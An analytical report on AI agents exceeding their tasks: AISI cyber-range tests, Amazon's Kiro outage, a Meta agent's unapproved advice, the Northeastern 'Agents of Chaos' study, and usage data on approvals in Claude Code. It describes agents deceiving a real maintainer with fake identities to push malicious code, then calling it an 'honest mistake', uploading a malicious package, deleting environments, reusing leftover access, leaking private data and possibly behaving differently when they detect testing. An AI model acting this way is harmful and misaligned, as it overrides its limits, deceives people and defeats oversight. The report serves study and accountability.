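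The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States put off deciding whether it will be binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the closed talks on the last night. At about two in the morning, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the adopted mandate is consistent with this account.

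ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating binding rules immediately.

Løvold thinks governments that want such rules will now have to pursue them outside this convention, an approach Russia has called counterproductive. States negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions that way. Neither Russia nor the United States joined those treaties, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would not bind two of the countries most active in developing such weapons.

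## Incident reports on AI agents that went beyond their task

The clause that diplomats debated in Geneva dealt with machines that change their own limits. An AI agent can also exceed its task if the people who set it up left out a limit. This happened in July 2026 at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models, when agents assigned to attack a simulated computer network began to act against real people and organisations. Amazon, Meta and a group of university researchers have also had agents exceed their tasks during more ordinary work.

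### The British test

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that resemble real ones. An agent has to break into the network and find a protected piece of data, working alone over many steps. To compare two ranges, AISI ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. It later found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, spread across 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

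Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that the agent first tried permitted methods and failed, then chose a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code under a false identity and used other false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. After an outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious, the agent called the problem an "honest mistake", then tried to add the code again. The maintainer never accepted it, and the run ended only when the agent used up its allowance of text.

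On 28 July, about three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. They stopped all the runs within about an hour.

Some agents also gained access through other agents. One posted public messages offering to cooperate with any agent working on the same challenge, and agents in later runs found and used the accounts it had left behind. No tester had given the later agents these accounts, so they could do more although no one had changed a setting. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reused access that another company's agent had left in public.

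### What the testers had authorised

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions similar to a real attacker's. It had also switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous actions, to measure the models' full ability. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, thought these two choices made the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising".

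The agents had access to much more than their instructions covered. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, and AISI meant to authorise attacks only on the simulated networks. But the prompt did not explain how the agents could use the internet or tell them to leave outsiders alone. AISI says it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions. In effect, the testers relied on that training to keep the agents away from outsiders, a limit that neither the prompt nor the network connection imposed.

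In some runs, the prompt also mistakenly put a network off limits that the agent needed for the intended solution, so the task seemed impossible within the rules. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with these faulty instructions, XenoSpectrum reports. The prompt also urged agents to "try different methods and tools" if their first approach failed, according to a reader who quoted it in a comment on security writer Bruce Schneier's blog. But AISI does not think the faulty prompt fully explains what happened, because some agents went out of scope even with correct instructions.

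Schneier read the prompt and concluded, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. That seems right about the open-source project, which no rule in the prompt expressly protected, but it is hard to reconcile with the seven runs in which an agent tried a route its instructions had ruled out.

The decision to allow internet access dated from earlier generations of models, when AISI had judged the risk acceptable. AISI admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Internet access matters far more if an agent can keep up several false identities for more than a day than if it can barely download a tool. The permission stayed the same while the models became able to do more with it, a form of scope creep similar to giving a homing missile more fuel.

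Open access alone does not explain the behaviour, though. The agents in all 122 runs had it, and the other five models took no unsanctioned action in their 44 runs, whereas Mythos 5 did so in 9 of 43, or 21 per cent. This suggests that the model matters, but 44 runs are few when five models share them. If each had about nine, the highest rate, p, that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of a clean record is given by the formula used earlier for the Golden Horde bombs:

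(1 − p)^9 = 0.05

This makes p about 28 per cent. Any one of the five models could therefore be as prone to such behaviour as Mythos 5 and have avoided it by luck, though it is less likely that all five did.

### What the agents treated as real

AISI asks readers to interpret the incident with caution. It observed a small number of events under unusual conditions, found no evidence of real-world harm, and cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It also cannot be certain whether, at any given point, the agents were reasoning about the people they contacted as real or as part of the exercise.

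The answer affects what would have prevented the attacks. If the agent mistook a real maintainer for a fictional one, its error resembles the Patriot's classification of a Tornado as a missile, and clearer information might have stopped it. If the agent would have continued anyway, the testers needed a barrier that did not depend on its judgement.

Anthropic has studied four related incidents, all in tests that one outside partner had built. According to the prompts, the agents had no internet access, but they did because somebody had misconfigured the test environment. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

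In one of these incidents, the model Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In its written reasoning, the model described the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Anthropic's researchers restarted the run from various points, with small changes to what the model could see. When they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

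In another of the incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Its reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic's researchers later edited the evidence to make this harder to believe, but the model kept attacking until they gave it unambiguous proof that the internet was real. A sentence about scope might therefore have prevented the attack by Opus 4.7, but it would have been a poor safeguard against Mythos 5.

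On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis of the July runs. According to XenoSpectrum, both found that Mythos 5 behaved more aggressively than any other model they compared, and that newer models were much less aggressive. Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped. AISI could not rule out that the newer models behaved cautiously because they had recognised that they were being tested.

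In Anthropic's earlier research, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time in a simulated version of such a task, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. This leaves the same doubt about whether they would behave better on the real internet or repeat Mythos 5's mistake there.

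### An outage at Amazon

In December 2025, customers in one of Amazon's 39 cloud regions lost access to Cost Explorer, a service that shows them what they are spending. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report based on four unnamed people and summarised in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, fix a problem on its own. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* adds that the agent reportedly chose to delete and recreate the environment.

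Significant changes normally need approval from several people. The deletion went through without that approval because the agent had inherited the access rights of the engineer in charge, which were too broad. This detail comes from Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, a fairly weak source, but it fits what Amazon has admitted.

Amazon published a rebuttal that called the interruption brief and extremely limited and attributed it to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and it denied the newspaper's claim of a second event. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The rebuttal does not explain how the misconfigured access controls led to the service failing, so it neither confirms nor denies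 the deletion.

Gizmodo objected that a person could have made the same error, but in this case an AI agent did. Amazon is right that tighter access would have prevented the deletion, but "user error" explains only why the agent was able to delete the environment. It doesn't explain why the agent did so, because according to the published accounts nobody had picked deletion as the way to fix the problem. A conventional tool, by contrast, deletes what somebody tells it to delete.

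The phrase also directs attention to one engineer. One of the newspaper's sources called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", which suggests that managers could have foreseen them too. Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80 per cent weekly use for its AI tools and was tracking adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. An outside investigator would want to ask whether this goal led the engineers to leave the agent unattended, which nobody has shown.

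### Bad advice at Meta

An employee at Meta posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an AI agent posted a wrong answer without waiting for the employee's approval. The agent changed nothing itself, but another employee followed its answer, which gave engineers access to a large quantity of company and user data they weren't authorized to see. Nobody discovered this for nearly two hours, according to the Australian magazine Information Age. Meta classed the incident as "SEV1", a very high rating on its internal scale.

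Meta said none of this would have happened if the engineer had "known better, or did other checks". The engineer had a chance to check, and there is no report that the engineer had to act within seconds, as a Patriot crew must. But the experiments on automation bias give reason to expect that some people will follow a machine's wrong advice, particularly if it appears where colleagues normally answer questions. An employer that lets an agent post there can foresee this. Meta's explanation also does not address why the agent could post without approval.

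### Wiping an email set-up to hide one message

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tried to provoke failures like these. In a study led from Northeastern University in Boston, they gave AI agents their own email accounts, file storage and chat channels on isolated virtual machines. Each agent had an owner, who configured it and controlled its permissions. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

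In the best-known case, a researcher who did not own the agent dealt with it as follows:

1. The researcher asked the agent to keep a secret, a made-up password, and it agreed.
2. The agent revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was. The researcher asked it to delete the email that contained the password.
3. The agent had no tool for deleting an email. Under repeated pressure it looked for alternatives and described resetting the whole email account as a "nuclear" option.
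4. The researcher approved the reset. The agent asked for confirmation, and the researcher approved again.
5. The agent wiped its own email set-up and reported that the secret was gone.

The owner, who had not been part of the exchange, had to reinstall the email software by hand. The message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website, because the agent had deleted only its local set-up. Information Age wrote that the agent had deleted the whole team's email database, which greatly overstates the damage.

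Asking for confirmation did not help because the agent asked the wrong person. Its instructions may have encouraged this, since Shapira (2026) writes on the project's website that the agents had "a mandate to be helpful to any researcher who asked". This duty to help outsiders did not come with a clear rule about which decisions only the owner could make.

In other cases in the study, the wording of a request affected what an agent disclosed. One agent refused to give a researcher the social security number in an email, but when the researcher asked for the email's full text, it sent all of it, including that number and a bank account number. The agent from the password case also gave a list of 124 emails to another researcher who was not its owner, and most of the emails had nothing to do with that researcher. The agents refused some requests that looked openly suspicious.

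### The five questions

The questions used to analyze the Zaporizhzhia drone strike also apply to these four cases. Some answers for the Amazon and Meta cases are based on press reports.

| Question | AISI | Amazon | Meta | Northeastern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did people fix beforehand? | The goal, the networks to attack and some systems to avoid | The problem to solve, and access rights that were too wide | Apparently, that the agent needed approval to post | Who owned the agent, and that it should help researchers |
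| What did they leave open? | How to use the internet | How to solve the problem | What to advise | How to get rid of a message without a tool for it |
| Who could stop it? | The testers, who noticed after about three days, and the maintainer, who refused the code | The engineers, who reportedly did not step in | The engineer who read the advice | The owner, whom the agent did not ask |
| Had conditions changed since somebody approved the settings? | Yes, the models had become more capable | Unclear | Unclear | No, the email set-up had never had a delete tool |
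| Whom did anyone hold responsible? | AISI blamed its own set-up in part, and the model's persistence | Amazon blamed the user | Meta blamed the engineer | Shapira and colleagues leave the question open |

The two companies blamed a nearby employee, which fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. AISI did not blame an employee, although its testers had also misconfigured something. One reason may be that AISI had less to lose by describing how its own choices had contributed. It is a public body whose job is to find dangerous behaviour in other organisations' models, whereas Amazon sells Kiro to customers.

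### Which failed, the permission or the instruction

Permissions limit an agent even if it misinterprets them, while instructions work only if the agent understands and follows them.

The failure at Amazon was in the agent's permissions, since the right access settings would have required other people's approval before it could delete the environment. There is no report that anyone told it not to. At Meta, an instruction probably failed instead. The agent could not have posted if the software had enforced approval, so people presumably only expected it to ask.

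The Northeastern agent could wipe its entire email set-up but could not delete a single email. With a delete tool, it would probably have removed the message and left the rest alone. Administrators who remove an agent's tools to make it safer should therefore check what it can still do instead.

AISI's case involved both kinds of failure. The internet connection worked as the testers intended, but it allowed the agent to write to a stranger as well as download a tool, and no instruction separated the two. In the seven runs on the forbidden route, the agent did not follow an existing instruction.

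OpenAI reports that in tests run by Irregular, a security company it works with, its models were told they had no internet access when they did. The fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and one model broke into the real site. "You have no internet access" describes the test environment but does not forbid anything, so when it turned out to be false, the model had no instruction about what to do with the connection.

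AISI has concluded that containment should not depend on the model complying with its limits. It is building finer network access controls and monitoring that can block an action during a run, and it will require testers to justify internet access each time. This is sensible because a blocked connection stays blocked however an agent interprets its prompt. But somebody still has to decide which connections to block and review that decision when a stronger model arrives.

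Narrow permissions also protect less if people with wider permissions act on what an agent tells them. Meta's agent did not need access to the data, because the engineer who followed its advice could expose it. The Mythos 5 agent could not add code to the open-source project, so it tried to persuade someone who could.

The Northeastern agents had permission to edit any file in their workspace, including those containing their own operating instructions. A rule like the UN's December clause would have required a person to step in before any significant change to those instructions.

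### What the reports can and cannot establish

Shapira and colleagues point out that a single concrete example is enough to prove a weakness exists. They did not try to estimate how often agents fail, and their 20 researchers were looking for failures. AISI's report is likewise strong evidence that agents can deceive real people without being told to, but we can't infer much from it about how often they will.

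The apparent rate depends greatly on which runs someone counts. In the July tests, agents went out of scope in 10 of 122 runs:

10 / 122 ≈ 8 per cent

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, and found only its four known incidents, which covered seven runs, and nothing else as severe:

7 / 481,000,000 ≈ 1.5 in 100 million

Neither figure reliably shows how agents behave in ordinary work. AISI had removed the usual filters and given its agents a hacking task. Most of Anthropic's transcripts probably came from tasks in which the agent had no internet connection or no reason to attack anything.

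Few incidents become public. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents went against users' wishes, escaped from a test environment or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Companies have little reason to publish the rest. Amazon had an internal report on its outage, but the public learned about it only from people who spoke to a newspaper.

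A company's account of its own incidents can also be wrong without being dishonest. On 30 July, Anthropic described three of its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning had referred to the internet as a simulation. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had also missed the fourth incident. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but readers of the July account had no way to know it was too favourable.

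Some commentators wondered whether Anthropic and OpenAI made their disclosures as a stunt to show how powerful their products are, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. AISI's findings make this less plausible, since AISI has no product to sell.

AISI was unusually open. It published a 35-page technical report within a week. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, an otherwise critical article, calls the report "admirably thorough". The report includes the full prompt, which outsiders needed to judge whether the agents broke a rule. Schneier notes that the companies had not published the prompts for their own incidents. US Central Command took far longer to release even a summary on the F/A-18.

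General security monitoring, not the evaluation, uncovered the agents' behaviour, after they had been contacting real people for days. AISI still presents itself rather favourably in places, for example when it writes that it exists to uncover exactly this kind of behaviour in controlled evaluations.

Outside investigators could correct for this if they get enough access. AISI said in August that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review and was still working out the scope. The review was still to come in late October. METR has already investigated another case, in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days. Two METR staff and a contractor spent six days on OpenAI's premises for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI could redact the result, but according to beSpacific's *Brief independent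 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators stated that, apart from redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Anthropic has offered METR more time to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially eight weeks with access to staff and transcripts.

These investigators have a transcript of each step an agent took, and they can rerun the agent from any point with one fact changed, as Anthropic did when it added clues about authorisation. The boards that examined the Patriot and the Hsiung Feng III could not rerun events this way, for example by repeating the Tornado's flight with a working IFF. The method is limited because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its actions. In Anthropic's tests, an automated monitor even concluded from Mythos 5's reasoning that the attack was only a simulation.

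Evaluators who report incidents may also lose access to new models. Anthropic kept its next model out of AISI's pre-release testing and paused some external cyber evaluations, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. If evaluators come to expect this loss of access, they will have a reason to report less.

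## Usage data on how much people let AI agents decide

Companies that run AI agents record what users approve and when they step in. These records are evidence of how much authority people ordinarily give agents and whether the amount is growing, which incident reports can't show even when they establish that an agent exceeded its task. Users of Anthropic's programming agent, for example, approve fewer actions themselves as they gain experience. It is harder to tell whether they decided to hand over that authority or gradually stopped exercising it.

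### What Anthropic logged

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of records. The first comes from Claude Code, the programming agent, where the company can link a user's sessions and follow the work from start to finish. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a program or sending a message) by agents that customers built on Claude. Anthropic cannot join these calls into sessions, so most of the evidence on people's habits comes from programmers using one product.

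For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the underlying data, so they had Claude classify it. Claude classified 73 per cent of the customers' tool calls as having some human involvement. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers found in their checks that Claude sometimes marked human involvement where there was none. It classified 0.8 per cent of the actions as irreversible, such as emailing a customer, which is about 8,000 actions in the sample.

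To measure how long the agent works unaided, Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and barely changed over the period studied. Between October 2025 and January 2026, however, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat, possibly because many new users had joined and others had returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

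How long an agent works is a rough measure of its authority, because it can spend 45 minutes running tests that somebody listed for it or delete a database in a second.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

During the study, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, which rose to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among people with around 10 sessions. In effect, many users moved from approving each action (management by consent) to letting it act and stepping in when needed (management by exception).

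These figures compare people with different amounts of experience, so they do not necessarily show how any one person changed. The study's figures on experience cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it 152 days later. To reach 750 sessions in that time, a user needed:

750 / 152 ≈ 4.9 sessions a day

People who use an agent that heavily may have preferred automatic approval from the start. A later Anthropic analysis covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two sessions each, which is too few to track a person's habits.

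The customers' agents show a similar pattern. People were less involved in tasks that left the agent more to work out. A person was involved in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67 per cent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

When users approve each action, they may not examine it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97 per cent of permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign that many click through by reflex. The figure alone is weak evidence of that, because a careful reviewer would also accept 97 per cent of prompts if only 3 per cent were objectionable. It is stronger evidence when combined with Anthropic's finding that paid testers caught fewer planted dangerous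 commands as their sessions went on.

Users are far more critical of plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those that Claude Code presents for approval. Many people may therefore judge the agent's proposed approach carefully but pay little attention to the individual commands that follow. Wood, who thinks that people need only set the rules a weapon follows, might find this reasonable as long as the commands stay within the plan.

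Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, and had a model grade how much harm each action could do and whether the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. The share was 2.4 per cent in "auto mode", where software reviews each action instead of the user. Because the sample includes only flagged sessions, neither figure is a rate for ordinary use, and the gap could partly reflect which sessions the software tends to flag. Still, users in the manual approval sessions saw a prompt before each harmful action and evidently did not always stop it.

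### How the laboratories measure their own delegation

AI companies also publish figures on how much of their own research and programming they hand to agents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic had its own models rate the work to estimate the first of these. By this estimate, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February.

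The word "leads" in Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) needs some care, because Claude led this work under human supervision. The growth in Claude's share also depends on where the raters set the threshold for leading. If Claude's part in many projects rose from just below that threshold to just above it, the share would jump although the work had changed only slightly.

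In October 2026, about 88 per cent of code changes at Google still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on one of its models, found no significant acceleration of AI research and development from end to end. The following month, however, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here covers AI that only helps scientists build its successors, so his statement and the report's finding could both be true.

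OpenAI measured how often its agents succeeded at work that people had already handed over. Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that the agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

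A reader might conclude that OpenAI delegates most and Google least, but one laboratory could produce all three figures in the same month. Suppose that an invented laboratory makes 100 code changes:

- People steer or contribute to 88 of them, and agents make the other 12 alone.
- In 14 of the 88, the person only supervises while the agent leads. Agents therefore lead 12 + 14 = 26 changes.
- Thirteen of the 100 are long tasks that people hand over completely. Agents finish six of these without help, and 6/13 is about 46 per cent.

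The figures also measure work more directly than decisions. An agent that writes 10,000 lines of code to an engineer's detailed design may decide less than one that changes a single access setting. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers who direct and review code instead of typing it, and says that an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The increase would also overstate the growth in the agents' authority if the engineers still made the main design choices.

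Anthropic's 26 per cent adds up many separate pieces of work. Each engineer may have had a good reason to let Claude lead a project, even if nobody decided that Claude should lead a quarter of the company's research. By publishing the total, Anthropic at least gives its managers and outsiders a chance to object.

### Four routes to a wider scope

An agent's scope can grow when users make approvals automatic. Suppose a developer gets tired of confirming that the agent may run programs written in Python and sets a rule that always allows them. The developer has routine tests in mind, but the rule permits almost anything, because a Python script can also delete files or send them to a stranger.

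Usage data support this route fairly well. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without asking. It also reports that 5 per cent allow any command and another 43 per cent have rules, like the one for Python, that allow nearly as much. Together these groups make up 48 per cent of active users, or about 24 per cent if the figures cover only users with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions also began in a mode that skips all permission checks. The data do not show how many users realised what they had allowed, and some programmers surely know what Python can do.

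Permissions can also stay in place after the task ends. The developer's rule remains in the settings, and a month later an agent with the job of tidying a folder can use it. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. That need not mean that people were becoming more trusting. Suppose that each week 2 per cent of the users without a rule add one, and that nobody ever deletes one. After a year, the share with a rule is:

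1 − 0.98^52 ≈ 0.65

Nearly two-thirds of users then have a standing permission, although people were no more willing to grant one in the last week than in the first. The data partly support this route, since the rules persist until somebody removes them and more users have them. The data do not show how often an agent uses an old rule for an unrelated task. Such reuse is only plausible, though in AISI's tests later agents did use accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

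A third possibility involves helper agents, which an agent starts to do part of its work. For example, an agent preparing a new version of an app might have a helper correct the spelling in the manual. If the helper inherits all of the first agent's access, it can also publish the app, even though nobody would knowingly give it that power for correcting spelling.

Amazon's Kiro agent inherited too much access from an engineer. At Anthropic, an agent assigned to set up read-only access to billing data tried to use a role with full administrative control, and auto mode blocked it. Neither case involved a helper agent. The usage figures do not measure what access helpers inherit, so it is plausible but unconfirmed that they inherit too much.

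The same is true of the fourth route, in which somebody puts a more capable model under old settings. The developer who always allowed Python may have been thinking of a model that wrote ten-line scripts. After an update, the same rule covers a model that can work for hours and use Python in ways the developer never considered. AISI's old decision to allow internet access is a documented example.

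Anthropic's figures on run length give this route little support. If better models were the only cause, the longest turns should have jumped in length with each new model, but they lengthened smoothly. Anthropic suggests that users were building trust and trying more ambitious tasks, and that the product was improving. The route is still possible, because a stronger model may do much more in the same 45 minutes.

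Auto mode does not fit neatly into any of the four routes. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began to make it the default for new sessions on several plans. For people who had never chosen a setting, the company rather than the user decided to let agents act without asking. The change also narrowed some agents' scope, because auto mode suspends rules as broad as the one for Python. Those rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

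### Trust that an agent has earned

Users may instead be widening the agent's scope on purpose, because they have learned what it does well. Anthropic favours this reading of its autonomy study. Users had to turn on automatic approval themselves, its use rose gradually with experience, and the people who used it most also interrupted the agent most. Anthropic concludes that these people were still overseeing the agent, but in a different way. It argues that good oversight depends on whether a person can step in when it matters, and it advises governments against requiring approval of every action.

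Anthropic's internal results fit this account. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. It makes sense to check an agent less if it succeeds more often, much as a commander gives more freedom to a lieutenant who has done well.

Anthropic also argues that people still give models less freedom than the models could handle. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, could complete half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, while very few turns in Claude Code lasted even 45 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable, because one measures how long a person would need and the other how long the agent ran. Being able to finish a task also doesn't mean that a model can stay within the limits set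 for it.

The evidence from interruptions is weaker than it first appears. The Decoder describes the rise from 5 to 9 per cent as slight, and concludes that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They may also be attempting harder tasks, which need more correction. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 per cent of interruptions. Another 17 per cent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Few of these reasons clearly involve an agent going beyond its task.

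Anthropic also treats more frequent interruptions by experienced customers as a sign of active monitoring, and fewer interventions by its own staff as a sign that the agent needed less help. Both explanations may be correct, but if either a rise or a fall can count as evidence that trust is well placed, we cannot use the number of interventions to test whether it is.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. This helps users who are not watching closely. It also means the model determines when a person gets to decide, which Davidovic calls initiative. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

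People seem to trust AI with important matters as well as trivial ones. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that more than half of roughly 250,000 Claude conversations involved somebody delegating a consequential task. The article summarises work by three research groups, including ones at Stanford and Oxford. The sample mixes ordinary chats with agent sessions, and a person who asks for advice on an important matter still makes the final choice.

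Anthropic has a commercial interest in both of its explanations. In February it described experienced users as attentive monitors, and in August it described many users as approving prompts by reflex. These may be different people, but both descriptions help justify a product that asks for approval less often.

### How to tell the two readings apart

Researchers would learn more from which turns people interrupt than from how many. Suppose that two users each run 1,000 turns, that the agent exceeds its task in 10 of them, and that both users interrupt 90 turns, or 9 per cent. If the first interrupts for reasons unrelated to the overreach, such as impatience, the expected number of overreaching turns that this user stops is:

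10 × 0.09 = 0.9

The second user watches for overreach and stops eight of the ten. Anthropic's published interruption rate would be the same for both users, although only the second exercises much control.

The two readings also predict different behaviour in other situations:

| What to examine | If scope is creeping | If users are extending earned trust |
|---|---|---|
| One person's permissions over several months | They pile up, and the person rarely removes any | They widen for tasks the agent has done well and stay narrow for others |
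| Settings after a serious mistake by the agent | They stay the same | The user tightens them, at least for similar tasks |
| Settings after a new model arrives | Old rules carry over without review | The user reviews them or tries the model on small tasks first |
| A harmless action outside the task, which researchers plant in an automatically approved session | Few users notice | Experienced users usually stop it |
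| Users' own account of what their rules allow | Many underestimate it | Most describe it correctly |

The answer may differ even for one person. A developer who adds a rule allowing Python in January, after weeks of good results, has extended trust deliberately. If the developer has forgotten the rule by June, when a different model is working under it on a different project, the agent's scope has grown without the developer deciding to expand it.

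Anthropic could study the first three rows using its own records, because it can link a user's Claude Code sessions over time. For the last two, researchers would need to test or question users directly. Most participants in the laboratory experiments on oversight supervised a task they had just been given, so those experiments provide little evidence about permissions that people granted months ago and no longer think about.
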